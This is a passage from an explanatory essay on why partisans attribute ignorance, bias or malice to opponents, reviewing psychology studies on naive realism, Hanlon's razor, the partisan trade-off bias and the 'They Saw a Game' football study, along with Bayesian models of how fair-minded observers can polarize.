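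The North Carolina study comes closest to measuring motives, since its questions were about why people had voted as they did. It also had the widest gap between unintelligence and immorality, at 0.99 points. But a vote on hunting rights or the maximum income tax does much less harm than rocket fire, and opponents may seem more malicious when they do more harm. None of these studies had people choose from a single list of selfishness, hatred, bias and ignorance, so which fault ranks highest depends partly on which ones the researchers offered.

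### Naive realism

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross offer naive realism as an explanation of why people look for a fault in those who disagree with them. Naive realism, an idea Lee Ross and Andrew Ward had developed earlier, is the conviction that one sees the world as it is. It leads people to expect that any reasonable person with the same information will agree with them. When someone doesn't, they conclude that the person must be uninformed, biased or of an unusual character.

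Pronin and colleagues suggest that people often begin with the kindest explanation, that the other person lacks information. They try to supply it and expect this to persuade them. When it fails, they turn to less kind explanations, such as bias. This might partly explain why the strongly involved people in Reeder's studies were the most suspicious, since they have probably had more failed arguments, but the researchers didn't test this.

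In one study that Pronin and colleagues describe, people chose among five positions on American policy toward Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, ranging from all-out war on terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy. They then rated how far eight influences lay behind various positions. Four were good grounds for a view, such as logic or knowledge of the region, and four were distorting influences, such as wishful thinking. Half the participants explained their own view, and the other half explained the view of other people who shared it. Both groups credited good grounds far more than distorting influences. They saw more bias behind the position they found next most acceptable, and much more behind the one they found least acceptable. Vanity can't fully explain this, since people were about as generous to others who agreed with them as to themselves.

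A second study measured how these judgments changed with the amount of disagreement. Stanford students gave their opinions on ten topics, from abortion to Dick Cheney, then read the answers of an anonymous fellow student. The more they disagreed with the other student, the fewer good reasons they credited that student with (a correlation of −0.58), but they saw only slightly more bias (0.18). In *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues asked about reasons directly and also found that participants assumed opponents were less likely than allies to have good ones.

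People rarely see themselves as biased, and Pronin and colleagues think introspection is part of the reason. Most biases leave no trace that a person can notice, so someone can look inward, find nothing and conclude that he was fair. He will still not accept the same assurance from an opponent. In another of their studies, Harvard students said that looking inward was a good way to check themselves for bias, but a worse way for other students to do so. Being told about a bias may not help. In *I AM Being Fair*, researchers induced participants to favor people they liked, but the participants reported that liking had not influenced them. The participants failed to correct for the bias even after the researchers explained it and asked them to.

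The same thing happens with group membership. Arab and Jewish students each said that belonging to their own group enlightened a person's view of the Middle East more, and biased it less, than belonging to the other group did. An outsider might say that each group knows things the other doesn't and has loyalties that color its judgment.

Naive realism explains charges of ignorance and bias better than charges of hatred, because it doesn't imply that people who disagree wish anyone harm. According to the theory, disagreement itself prompts people to call their opponents ignorant or biased, whether or not they are, so the theory doesn't show that such charges are false.

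### What follows from seeing an opponent as biased

Seeing opponents as biased is milder than seeing them as hateful, but Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, found that it can still make a conflict worse. Their studies showed that people see those who disagree with them as biased. In one set of studies, described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, the adversary was a university president. Further analysis suggested that this perception of bias explained the link between disagreeing with people and taking a more aggressive approach toward them.

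Kennedy and Pronin then prompted participants to see an adversary as biased, and those participants responded more combatively. Others in turn saw people who responded this way as more biased and less worthy of cooperative gestures. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral". Because they manipulated the perception, their results are better evidence of causation than the Israeli survey on attributed hatred and willingness to negotiate. The effect may arise because people who think evidence won't persuade a biased opponent see pressure as their only option.

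*When Cooperation and Compromise Fail* reports five studies, on several issues, in which opponents did not stop the spiral by giving ground. Participants judged opponents as negatively motivated, untrustworthy and less moral than people who shared their views, even when those opponents honestly tried to compromise. They faulted their opponents' morals as well as their reasoning, which is another reason not to read Hartman's results as showing that partisans think their opponents are merely foolish.

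### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is the well-known advice to "never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Ballantyne and Ditto say they know of no earlier philosophical or scientific work that examines it directly. They take "malice" to include self-interest, prejudice and lack of empathy as well as ill will, and "stupidity" to include being misinformed, misled or inattentive as well as being slow. On this reading, when a person's error could plausibly come from either a moral or an intellectual defect, the razor is advice not to blame the moral defect if the intellectual one explains the error adequately. It doesn't apply where only one explanation is plausible, such as when someone fails at simple arithmetic.

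Ballantyne and Ditto consider two arguments for Hanlon's razor. One is that it makes people more accurate, because they are too quick to see malice. Besides Reeder's studies and the love-and-hate ratings, they cite *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* (Walmsley and O'Madagain, 2020), in which 323 people read stories about fictional characters and expected them to act on their worst motive. But Hartman's results, published the year after Ballantyne and Ditto's paper, suggest that American partisans already blame their opponents' reasoning more than their morals. Partisans might still see too much malice, but following the razor would mean favoring an explanation they already favor.

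Hanlon's razor advises against attributing to malice what stupidity can explain. Ballantyne and Ditto argue that even if people do see too much malice, the razor's accuracy depends on how often malice is the cause. In many disputes, one side isn't mistaken at all. Some people do act from malice, and others from both malice and stupidity. Ballantyne and Ditto say President Nixon's order to break into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist, after Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, was plausibly both stupid and bad.

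Their objection can also be stated using Bayes' rule. If malice would explain the error as well as stupidity does, the error doesn't help the observer choose between them, and the observer must rely on the prior, as with the thrifty and the spiteful legislator. Following the razor in effect means adopting a prior that favors stupidity. Whether that prior is good depends on the opponent.

The second argument for the razor is that it makes people more charitable, and so easier to deal with, even if it makes their judgments somewhat less accurate. Ballantyne and Ditto agree that people who see a conflict as a clash of goals tend to be less cooperative, but they doubt that the razor reliably changes this. Some people would rather be called wicked than stupid. Observers may also decide that ignorance is itself a moral failing, as some did with people who refused to wear masks during the Covid-19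 pandemic, or feel pleased with themselves for being generous to people they consider inferior. Kennedy and Pronin's results add to these doubts, because the razor's "stupidity" would include bias, and seeing opponents as biased was enough to escalate a conflict.

There is also a risk of exploitation, since a dishonest person can pretend to have made an honest mistake. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Let $m$ be the probability, given everything the observer knows, that the cause is malice. Let $L$ be the loss from treating an honest mistake as malice, which is mostly lost cooperation, and let $E$ be the loss from treating malice as an honest mistake. It's better to assume a mistake when

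$$m < \frac{L}{L + E}$$

If being exploited would be as bad as losing a chance to cooperate, the observer should assume a mistake until malice is more likely than not. If it would be four times as bad, he should stop once the probability of malice, $m$, reaches 0.2. The razor is good advice with a neighbor who argues about immigration at a barbecue, because the loss from being exploited, $E$, is tiny, but bad advice with someone who wants control of the observer's savings.

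Repeated errors can also change $m$. Suppose a legislator's honest mistakes would benefit her donors half the time, and her self-serving ones 90% of the time. An observer who began with $m$ at 0.2 should raise it to 0.72 after four errors that all benefited the donors. But a sincere legislator who is biased toward her donors would make the same errors, so a one-sided record is evidence against ignorance but does little to distinguish bias from bad faith.

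Ballantyne and Ditto retell a story that Joe Biden told at Yale in 2015. As a young senator, he was disgusted that Jesse Helms had argued against a forerunner of the Americans with Disabilities Act, and complained that Helms didn't care about disabled people. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, told him that Helms and his wife had adopted a 14-year-old boy who wore leg braces after reading about him in a newspaper. Biden concluded that one should question a colleague's judgment but not his motives.

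The adoption is good evidence that Biden was wrong about Helms's motive, but it isn't evidence that Helms misunderstood the bill. Someone using the razor would turn to that explanation next, because the razor assumes that the opponent has made an error. Ballantyne and Ditto advise people to examine their own competence and motives before using it. Helms may have cared about disabled people, understood the bill, and objected more than Biden did to what it required of everyone else. In the hospital example, a legislator could agree with the observer that $p$ is 0.9 and $w$ is 1, but put the cost at 10 instead of 6. She would vote no, and she need not be selfish, malicious, biased or stupid.

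## The same act judged intentional or innocent depending on who did it

The love-and-hate studies, and most of the studies of stupidity and evil, asked people about whole groups. A Democrat who calls Republicans hateful and a Republican who calls them loyal may be thinking of different Republicans or different acts, and might still agree about any single case. Experiments that keep the act the same and change only the actor's side test agreement about motives more directly. For example, observers might read about the same vote on the same bill, with the same consequences, by a legislator described as either a Democrat or a Republican. If their judgments of her motive differ, the difference comes from how they see her party.

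These experiments also give an idea of how many people would judge an act the same way whoever did it. Each participant usually sees only one version, so the results can only set limits on that number. If 60 in 100 people call an act deliberate when an opponent does it, and 40 in 100 when an ally does it, then at least 20 in 100 would have answered differently had the actor been on the other side, and up to 80 would have given the same answer.

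### Side effects that a policy can't avoid

A legislator who votes against a spending bill because it costs too much may know that a hospital will close as a result and still not want it to close. Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *The partisan trade-off bias*, examined how Democrats and Republicans judge such consequences. In five studies, 1,236 participants made 2,126 judgments about policies on taxes, environmental regulation, gun control and voting rights. Each policy had side effects that its sponsors did not intend but could not avoid.

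Both Democrats and Republicans saw the side effects of the other party's policies as wanted and intended, but did not see the same types of side effects that way when their own party proposed the policy. A limit on power-plant emissions, for instance, might put coal miners out of work. A Republican with this bias would think the Democratic sponsors wanted that, while a Democrat would call it a regrettable side effect. If a Republican tax cut left less money for schools, their judgments would be reversed.

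The miners' losses were an unavoidable side effect of the emissions limit, so a sponsor who regretted them would still have to accept them to get the limit. Her support for it is therefore only weak evidence that she wanted them. Suppose sponsors who regret the losses would back the limit with probability 0.6, and sponsors who welcome them with probability 0.9. An observer who initially gave a 20% chance that she welcomed the losses should raise it to 27%, and one who began at 50% should go to 60%. If they had to answer yes or no, the first would say the losses were unintended and the second would say she wanted them, mainly because they trusted her to different degrees at the start.

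Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues also traced the bias to a lack of trust in the other party. In one experiment they manipulated trust and the bias shrank, which is good evidence that distrust helps cause it. They also found that the bias independently contributed to people's unwillingness to accept policy deals from the other party. This makes sense, since people who think their opponents want the harm will suspect that any deal they offer is a way of causing it.

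But people treat harmful side effects as intentional even when no political party is involved. The philosopher Joshua Knobe devised a case in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he cares only about profit, and goes ahead. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would instead help the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, most say he did not help it intentionally. In a recent replication, 90.5% of participants saw an intention in the harmful version and 92.5% saw none in the helpful one.

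Some of the partisan difference could therefore come from disagreement about how bad the side effect is, or whether the policy was worth it. According to *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended*, observers thought a harm was at most weakly intended if they believed the person had a good enough reason for causing it, such as ransoming his daughter from kidnappers. They were especially likely to call a harm intentional if it violated a sacred value, because few reasons seem good enough to justify that. A Democrat who considers the emissions limit urgent sees a good reason to accept its side effects and a Republican who considers it pointless doesn't, so they might disagree about the sponsors' intentions even if they trusted them equally. The trust experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, although observers who trust the sponsors more may also be more willing to believe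 their reasons.

It is also unclear what people mean when they call a harm "intentional". The four experiments in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) support the view that people take a question about intentionally helping literally, but not one about intentionally harming. Someone who says that the sponsors intentionally hurt the miners may mostly mean that the sponsors are to blame. This explanation is less plausible for another judgment that Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues found, that opponents *wanted* the side effect.

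### The same film seen from two sides

Psychologists compared two sides' views of one event long before they applied the idea to policy. On November 23, 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough college football game. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left the field with a broken nose in the second quarter, and a Dartmouth player broke his leg in the third. Princeton's student newspaper accused Dartmouth of deliberately trying to cripple Kazmaier. According to *Concerning the Princeton Game* in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, the two players who tackled him said they were trying to break up his usual play, a run or a pass, and denied trying to injure him. A referee close to the tackle saw nothing illegal in it. A hard tackle would look much the same whether or not the players meant to injure him.

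For *They Saw a Game* (1954), Hastorf and Cantril gave a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students a week after the game. Among Princeton students, 86% said that Dartmouth had started the rough play, and 11% blamed both teams. Among Dartmouth students, 36% blamed their own team, 2% blamed Princeton and 53% blamed both. Most students understood the charges against Dartmouth to be that its players were intentionally dirty or had tried to "get" Kazmaier. Only 4% of Princeton students saw no truth in the charges they had heard, compared with 57% of Dartmouth students.

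Hastorf and Cantril then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who marked every infraction they saw. Dartmouth students counted an average of 4.4 infractions by Princeton players, and Princeton students counted 4.2. But Dartmouth students counted 4.3 by Dartmouth players, while Princeton students counted 9.8. Princeton students called about two-thirds of Dartmouth's infractions flagrant. Dartmouth students called about half of them flagrant, but only about a third of Princeton's, so they were not simply excusing their own team. One Dartmouth alumnus who saw the film could not find the infractions he had heard about, so he telegraphed the college to ask it to mail him the missing part, adding that his group had splicing equipment.

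Hastorf and Cantril concluded that no single game existed "out there" for people to observe. Their figures suggest a less drastic conclusion, since supporters of both teams counted nearly the same number of infractions by Princeton and disagreed about Dartmouth's. The study also can't separate the effect of loyalty from that of information, because the students were not randomly assigned to a college and had at least two weeks to read and hear their own college's version of events before they saw the film.

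In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) removed most of this problem by showing everyone the same video of a demonstration and changing what they told people about it. Half the participants were told that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic. The other half were told that they were outside a campus recruitment office, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from serving in the American military. All of them played jurors in the protesters' lawsuit against the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police claimed that the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into the building. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, jurors had to decide whether the protesters had broken a law against *intentionally* obstructing, intimidating or threatening people there.

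Kahan and colleagues classified participants by cultural outlook. Roughly, hierarchical individualists respect traditional authority and think people should look after themselves, while egalitarian communitarians favor equality and shared responsibility. The table shows how many in each group saw the protesters blocking people, along with two answers from the football questionnaire.

| Judgment | First version or group | Second version or group | Difference |
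|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters blocked people (hierarchical individualists) | Military protest: 83% | Abortion protest: 62% | 21 points |
| Protesters blocked people (egalitarian communitarians) | Military protest: 35% | Abortion protest: 56% | 21 points |
| Dartmouth started the rough play | Princeton students: 86% | Dartmouth students: 36% | 50 points |
| Charges against Dartmouth were true or partly true | Princeton students: 90% | Dartmouth students: 39% | 51 points |

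So at least a fifth of each outlook group would have answered differently about the same footage if they had believed it showed the other protest. Hierarchical individualists saw more blocking than egalitarian communitarians in both versions, by 48 points for the military protest and six points for the abortion protest. They may have been harsher toward protesters in general, but that can't explain why the gap changed with the cause. Participants' answers about other details, such as whether the protesters screamed in people's faces, followed a similar pattern.

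Knowledge about the two kinds of protest doesn't explain why the groups moved in opposite directions. If abortion protesters block doors more often than gay-rights protesters do, knowing this would have made both groups suspect them more when the video was unclear. Some of the disagreement may also have been about the word "blocked" and not about what the protesters did. Viewers have to decide whether the word applies when a protester steps into someone's path for a moment, or stands close enough that people choose another way in.

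### An ambiguous shove

An actor's group can also affect judgments when observers share a stereotype about it, whether or not they belong to a rival group. For *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (1976), Duncan showed White undergraduates a videotape of an interaction that ended in an ambiguous shove. The students believed it was happening live in another room. Duncan varied the race of both the person who shoved and the person who was shoved. The students labeled the shove as more violent when it came from a Black man than from a White man. They also tended to attribute a White man's shove to the situation and a Black man's to the kind of person he was.

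The second result resembles the partisan trade-off bias, in which people attribute the side effects of an ally's actions to circumstances and those of an opponent's actions to what the opponent wanted. But all of Duncan's observers were White, so they might have been favoring their own group or applying a stereotype that Black observers would have shared. In *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, Sagar and Schofield asked 40 Black and 40 White sixth-grade boys about ambiguously aggressive acts, which could be seen as rough play or bullying. Both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when a Black person did them. The Black boys were not favoring their own group, so a stereotype is the more likely explanation. The boys' ratings of personal characteristics, however, depended mostly on each individual's behavior rather than his race.

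Observers who share a stereotype agree, even if they are all wrong. Members of rival parties judge the same side effects in opposite ways, and this difference between observers affects whether people agree about each other's goals.

### Changing only the party label

Calling someone a liar is a judgment about intention, since an honest mistake is not a lie. In two preregistered experiments, 520 Democrats and 520 Republicans read about fictional politicians who gave false impressions in interviews. The researchers described the politician as a Democrat to some participants and a Republican to others. Some politicians stated a falsehood outright, while others said something literally true but misleading, as Bill Clinton did when, after his sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky had ended, he said that there "is not" one. The topics, such as unemployment and economic growth, did not favor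 either party.

People gave slightly higher lie ratings to politicians from the other party. In the first experiment, with 400 participants, the difference was statistically significant for misleading statements (p = 0.014) but not for outright lies (p = 0.14). In the second, with 640, it was significant for both. Every difference was small, and people still tended to agree that politicians from their own party had lied. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 92%.

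In the second experiment, participants also predicted how others would answer, and they expected far more bias than there was. Democrats expected Republicans' ratings of misleading statements by Democratic and Republican politicians to differ by 2.41 standard deviations, which would mean an overlap of only about 23%. Republicans expected Democrats' ratings to differ by 1.64 standard deviations, an overlap of about 41%. Participants even expected considerable bias from members of their own party.

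People readily attributed intent to the sponsors of the other party's policies, but the bias was small here, possibly because these stories were about deliberate deception. Participants had little left to infer about the politician's motive and only had to decide whether to call the deception lying. The sponsor of an emissions limit, by contrast, may or may not want the miners to lose their jobs, and her party is one of the few clues. The researchers had expected misleading statements to produce more bias than outright lies, because a loyal listener could insist that a misleading statement was literally true, but they found no significant difference. They also point out that the results might have been different for abortion or immigration, or for real politicians such as Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

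People may also judge a lie by the purpose they think it has. In another set of experiments, people found flagrant falsehoods more acceptable when a politician on their own side told them, especially when the falsehood advanced the party's stated agenda. They were less forgiving of falsehoods about the politician's own past, or ones meant to keep eligible people from voting. Partisans can also excuse their side's conduct without deceiving themselves about it, and may see its motives as clearly as their opponents do. PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* describes an experiment by a researcher named Teas in which Republicans appeared to distinguish between what is democratic and what is fair in political competition.

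In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), naming a speaker's party almost never made a significant difference to how people reacted to the speaker's statement. The researchers randomly gave people one of two versions of a survey. One introduced each statement with the speaker's supposed party, for example "A Democrat says", and the other left the party out. The researchers had thought that people might react worse to statements from the opposing party and better to statements from their own. The result is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because partisans responded in predictable ways to each party's set of statements. If a statement already sounds like something a Democrat would say, telling people that a Democrat said it adds little. The experiment also measured how people felt about the statements and whether they agreed with them, not why they thought the speaker had made them.

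The party label mattered more when the proposal belonged to neither party. Washington State University reports an experiment in which 800 adults read about a hypothetical Senate bill to fund state programs against water pollution, with only the sponsors' party varied. Democrats who favored the proposal supported it whoever the sponsors were. Republican support fell by about 18% when the sponsors were Democrats instead of Republicans or a bipartisan group. Suspicion of the Democratic sponsors' motives is one possible reason for the drop, but the experiment measured support for the bill, not what Republicans thought the sponsors wanted. It also doesn't show that only Republicans respond this way. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives both rated otherwise identical information more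 favorably when it supported their politics, to about the same extent.

Judgments of officials also depend on the topic, and voters from different parties seem to agree more when they share a goal. Political Science Now's *How Partisanship Twists Accountability* describes two experiments by Bonilla, in which voters judged whether officials had kept their promises. On immigration, a polarized issue, voters were biased but still gave some credit to officials from the other party who kept their word. On human trafficking, which both parties want to stop, Democrats and Republicans both rewarded officials who kept their promises, and were more forgiving across party lines when an official only partly kept one.

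### Party as evidence about intention

An observer can reasonably judge the same act differently depending on the politician's party, because party is evidence of motive. Democrats and Republicans campaign for different things. Suppose a new election rule makes it harder for students to vote, and an observer knows only the sponsor's party. If students mostly vote for the other party, the sponsor has a motive to keep them from voting that a sponsor from the party they support would lack, so the observer can reasonably think she is more likely to have wanted that effect.

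The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost raised a similar objection to the work of Ditto and colleagues, arguing that the experiments Ditto's team had combined measured rational Bayesian updating rather than partisan bias. Someone with good reason to trust a source or believe a claim should be easier to persuade with evidence that fits. Applied to motives, the objection is that the same act is not quite the same evidence when a different person does it. Even the trust experiment by Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues is open to this reading, because a rational observer given a reason to trust the other party should become less suspicious of its policies' side effects.

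The objection can justify treating the two parties differently, but Democrats and Republicans with the same information about the parties should adjust their judgments in the same direction. Both would think a Republican sponsor more likely to want some side effects and a Democratic sponsor more likely to want others. In the trade-off studies, each side instead saw intent in the other party's side effects and not in its own. For this to be rational, the two sides must start from different beliefs about the parties, perhaps because they have different experiences or hear different news. That is possible, and a formal model shows how fair-minded observers can end up far apart, but it leaves open whether those starting beliefs are justified.

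As with the ratings of love and hate, Democrats and Republicans can't both be right about the same sponsors, and these experiments can't show which side is wrong. When the politicians are fictional, nothing in the story establishes what the sponsor privately hoped for, so there is no fact to check. A Republican who suspects an invented Democrat may be applying what he has learned from real ones, and whether he learned it correctly depends on what real Democrats want.

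## How the same evidence can lead fair-minded observers to opposite motives

Democrats and Republicans who reason equally well can judge the same side effects in opposite ways if they start from different beliefs about the parties. Even two observers who start with the same opinion of a party, watch it do the same things, and revise their opinions by Bayes' rule can reach very different conclusions about its motives if they disagree about whether those things are good.

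### Two observers and five laws

Suppose two observers each think a party is 50% likely to be principled and 50% likely to be hostile. They also agree about how each kind of party behaves. A principled party proposes a law with probability 0.9 if the law is beneficial and 0.1 if it is harmful. A hostile party cares about hurting its rivals and not about the law's merits, so it proposes the law with probability 0.6 either way. The observers disagree only about how likely laws of this kind are to be beneficial, which the first puts at 80% and the second at 20%.

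Neither is certain about the law's merits, so each has to average over the two possibilities. If $b$ is the probability that the law is beneficial, then

$$P(\text{law} \mid \text{principled}) = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)$$

This comes to 0.74 for the first observer and 0.26 for the second. Both put the figure for a hostile party at 0.6. When the party proposes the law, the first observer's probability that it is principled becomes

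$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.55$$

and the second's becomes 0.30. The table shows what happens as the party proposes more laws of the same kind, each with merits independent of the others, and then what one further law would do if both observers knew for certain whether it was beneficial.

| What the party has proposed | First observer: "principled" | Second observer: "principled" |
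|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One law | 55% | 30% |
| Three laws | 65% | 7.5% |
| Five laws | 74% | 1.5% |
| Five laws, then one that both know is beneficial | 81% | 2.2% |
| Five laws, then one that both know is harmful | 32% | 0.3% |

After five laws, the second observer is almost sure that the party is hostile, while the first thinks it is probably principled. Both began with the same opinion of the party and the same theory of how parties behave, so the second isn't more suspicious by temperament. He saw the party repeatedly propose things that he thought a principled party would usually avoid.

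The last two rows show that when the two observers agree on a law's merits, their views move in the same direction, but they converge slowly. The second observer would have to see eleven laws he knew were beneficial before he again thought the party was more likely principled than hostile. A harmful law is much stronger evidence than a beneficial one in this example, because a principled party proposes harmful laws a sixth as often as a hostile party does and beneficial laws one and a half times as often.

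An observer can think a law is probably good and still think worse of the party that proposed it. With these numbers, anyone who gives the law less than a 62.5% chance of being beneficial will lower their opinion of its sponsors. Someone at 60% calculates that a principled party would propose it with probability 0.58, slightly lower than the probability for a hostile party. So two people who nearly agree about the law, at 60% and 65%, would revise their opinions of the party in opposite directions, though only by a little.

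The first proposal also makes both observers more confident that the law is beneficial, because a party that might be principled supports it. The first observer's confidence rises from 80% to 90%, and the second's from 20% to 35%. For the sixth law, the first observer's confidence would rise from 80% to 93%, but the second's would stay at 20%, because he now thinks the sponsor is hostile and no longer treats its support as evidence that a law is beneficial.

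Yet the two still agree about what a law's effects would imply about a party's motives. If they knew only that a party had proposed a beneficial law, both would say it was 60% likely to be principled, and if the law was harmful, 14%. If an audit established that all five laws had been beneficial, both would have to conclude that the party was 88% likely to be principled. They disagree about the party's motives only because they disagree about whether its laws were beneficial, although by the end their argument may not seem to be about the laws.

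The example leaves out the kindest explanation, that the party meant well but misjudged the law. If both observers assume that a principled party misjudges a law's merits 30% of the time, then after five laws the second observer puts the chance that the party is principled at 12% instead of 1.5%. The first puts it at 49%, because he now thinks a principled party has a 59.6% chance of proposing a law like these, almost the same as the 60% he gives a hostile one. Allowing for honest mistakes narrows the gap between the observers considerably, but it also makes the party's record less informative to everyone.

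### When evidence can push people apart

Psychologists have often treated it as irrational for two people to see the same evidence and become more certain of opposite conclusions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when this is consistent with Bayes' rule. They assumed that the two people agree about what causes what, and how strongly, and differ only in their prior beliefs.

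If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis in question, two observers can't move their beliefs in opposite directions. They must agree about which hypothesis makes the evidence more likely, so both shift toward it. This is why both observers of the legislator who voted against a road in her own district became more confident that she was thrifty. Observers can move in opposite directions if a second factor also affects the evidence and they have different priors about it. In the example of the five laws, the hypothesis is about the party's motive and the second factor is the merit of the law.

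Jern and colleagues illustrate this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob have the same idea of good chess, and when they glance at the board, they agree that white has the stronger position. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better.

The researchers then applied this to several experiments that others had cited as evidence of biased reasoning. In the best known, from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their existing views. Jern and colleagues suppose that a reader also believes that researchers tend to find what they expect and that most experts disagree with him about the death penalty.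 He can then attribute the unwelcome study to the experts' bias. With the numbers they chose, a supporter who was 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime would be about 88% sure after reading both studies, and an opponent would go from 20% to about 12%. They claim only that the data can't rule out that the participants reasoned this way.

To test whether such cases were rare, Jern and colleagues generated random probabilities for three kinds of causal structure that allow divergence, and gave two simulated people different priors. The two people's beliefs diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the setup. Divergence therefore doesn't require specially chosen probabilities, but it's the less common result.

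Jern and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way on a subject nobody had feelings about. The 417 participants read about a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two of them "allozedic" and two "hypozedic". A chart showed how common each disease was, and two test results contradicted each other. In one version, one test pointed to a rare disease in the less likely class and the other to a common disease in the more likely class. The first test was probably wrong, so participants should have become more certain of the class they already favored. When the researchers reminded them that both tests couldn't be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose results gave no clue about which test was wrong. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain, although more people became surer than in the control group. The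 researchers call these results "qualified support".

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. Again, a larger share became more certain when the evidence called for it than in the control group (45% against 31%), but the average size of the change was no different. The results were the same for 1,206 people who read about problems in their home state, and a threatened tax increase made no significant difference to how they revised their beliefs. In the model that fitted best, people keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. Participants were much better at becoming less certain when the evidence called for it than at becoming more certain. If observers of political parties are like these participants, their views would probably diverge more slowly than those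 of the two observers of the five laws, who do the arithmetic perfectly.

### An authority that rejects false claims

Jern and colleagues studied beliefs in general. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, modeled how observers respond when an authority, such as an election official, publicly rejects a claim as false, which the researchers call debunking. Observers in the model judge both whether the claim is false and why the official rejected it, and each judgment depends on the other.

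In the model, observers assume that the authority weighs two things:

$$U(a) = \alpha_{\text{bias}}\, U_{\text{target}}(a) + \alpha_{\text{accuracy}}\, U_{\text{accuracy}}(a)$$

Here $a$ is the authority's action, either debunking the claim or leaving it alone. $U_{\text{target}}$ is the harm to the people or point of view behind the claim, which is −1 if the authority debunks the claim and 0 if not. The weight $\alpha_{\text{bias}}$ runs from −0.5, for an authority that wants to harm them, to 0.5, for one that wants to protect them. $U_{\text{accuracy}}$ is highest when the action matches how likely the claim is to be true, and $\alpha_{\text{accuracy}}$, from 0 to 1, is how much the authority cares about accuracy.

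The authority then chooses by the same softmax rule that describes the legislator's vote. If $L$ is the probability that the claim is true, the rule reduces to

$$P(\text{debunk}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[\alpha_{\text{accuracy}}(1-2L)\; -\; \alpha_{\text{bias}}]}}$$

With $\beta$ at 10, the value Radkani and colleagues use, an impartial authority that cares a lot about accuracy ($\alpha_{\text{accuracy}} = 0.8$) would debunk a claim with a 20% chance of being true about 99% of the time, and one with an 80% chance less than 1% of the time. An authority that cares little about accuracy (0.2) and is biased against the people making the claim (−0.3) would debunk the first claim about 98% of the time and the second 86% of the time. So debunking by the first authority is strong evidence that the claim is false, but debunking by the second is evidence of little except its bias.

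Observers don't know which authority they are watching. They apply Bayes' rule to the claim and the motives at once:

$$P(L, \alpha_{\text{bias}}, \alpha_{\text{accuracy}} \mid a) \propto P(a \mid L, \alpha_{\text{bias}}, \alpha_{\text{accuracy}}) \times P(L, \alpha_{\text{bias}}, \alpha_{\text{accuracy}})$$

Under the model, someone who is sure that the claim is true will see bias or indifference to the truth as the most likely explanations for the rejection, while someone who is sure that the claim is false can explain the rejection without them.

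The researchers simulated pairs of groups with different views on one topic. One group thought claims from a certain point of view were, on average, 80% likely to be true, and the other thought they were 20% likely. Both groups began with the same beliefs about an authority, then watched it debunk five claims in a row from that point of view. They updated their beliefs after each debunking and carried them into the next. The researchers varied how sure the groups were about the topic, how accurate and how biased they thought the authority was, and how sure they were of its accuracy and of its bias. Three settings for each of these five factors gave 243 pairs.

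The two groups came to agree about the topic in only a minority of the pairs. Most often they kept disagreeing, and sometimes they also came to disagree about the authority. In one example, both groups began very sure about the topic and unsure about the authority. After the authority rejected the claims five times, the group that believed them still did, and now thought the authority cared little about the truth and was strongly biased. The other group thought it cared a lot about accuracy and was at most slightly biased. In another example, both groups began unsure about the topic but confident that the authority was accurate and impartial, and the believers changed their minds.

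Debunking worked best when the groups held their views loosely, trusted the authority's accuracy, and thought it was impartial or biased *toward* the claims it rejected. An authority that rejects claims it seems to favor resembles the thrifty legislator who votes against money for her own district. Both act against their apparent interest, which leaves fewer alternative explanations for what they do. In a few pairs, the groups ended up further apart on the topic than they had started, though debunking never made anyone more confident of the claims it rejected.

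Disagreement about the authority also spread to other topics. The researchers kept each group's final opinion of the authority and had the same authority debunk five claims on a related topic, on which both groups were at 50% and very unsure. The groups' beliefs usually diverged, but by a median of only about eight percentage points and by about 30 at most. The two observers of the five laws would diverge too. If the party proposed a law on a subject about which both were at 50%, the first would become 78% confident that the law was beneficial, while the second would stay at 50%.

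These results don't predict how often debunking fails, because the 243 pairs are a grid of settings that the researchers chose, and a different grid would have produced a different proportion. Radkani and colleagues also say the model's most significant limitation is that they had not compared it with real people's inferences. However, they derived it from a model of how observers interpret punishment, which has been tested against people's inferences.

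### Punishment in invented societies

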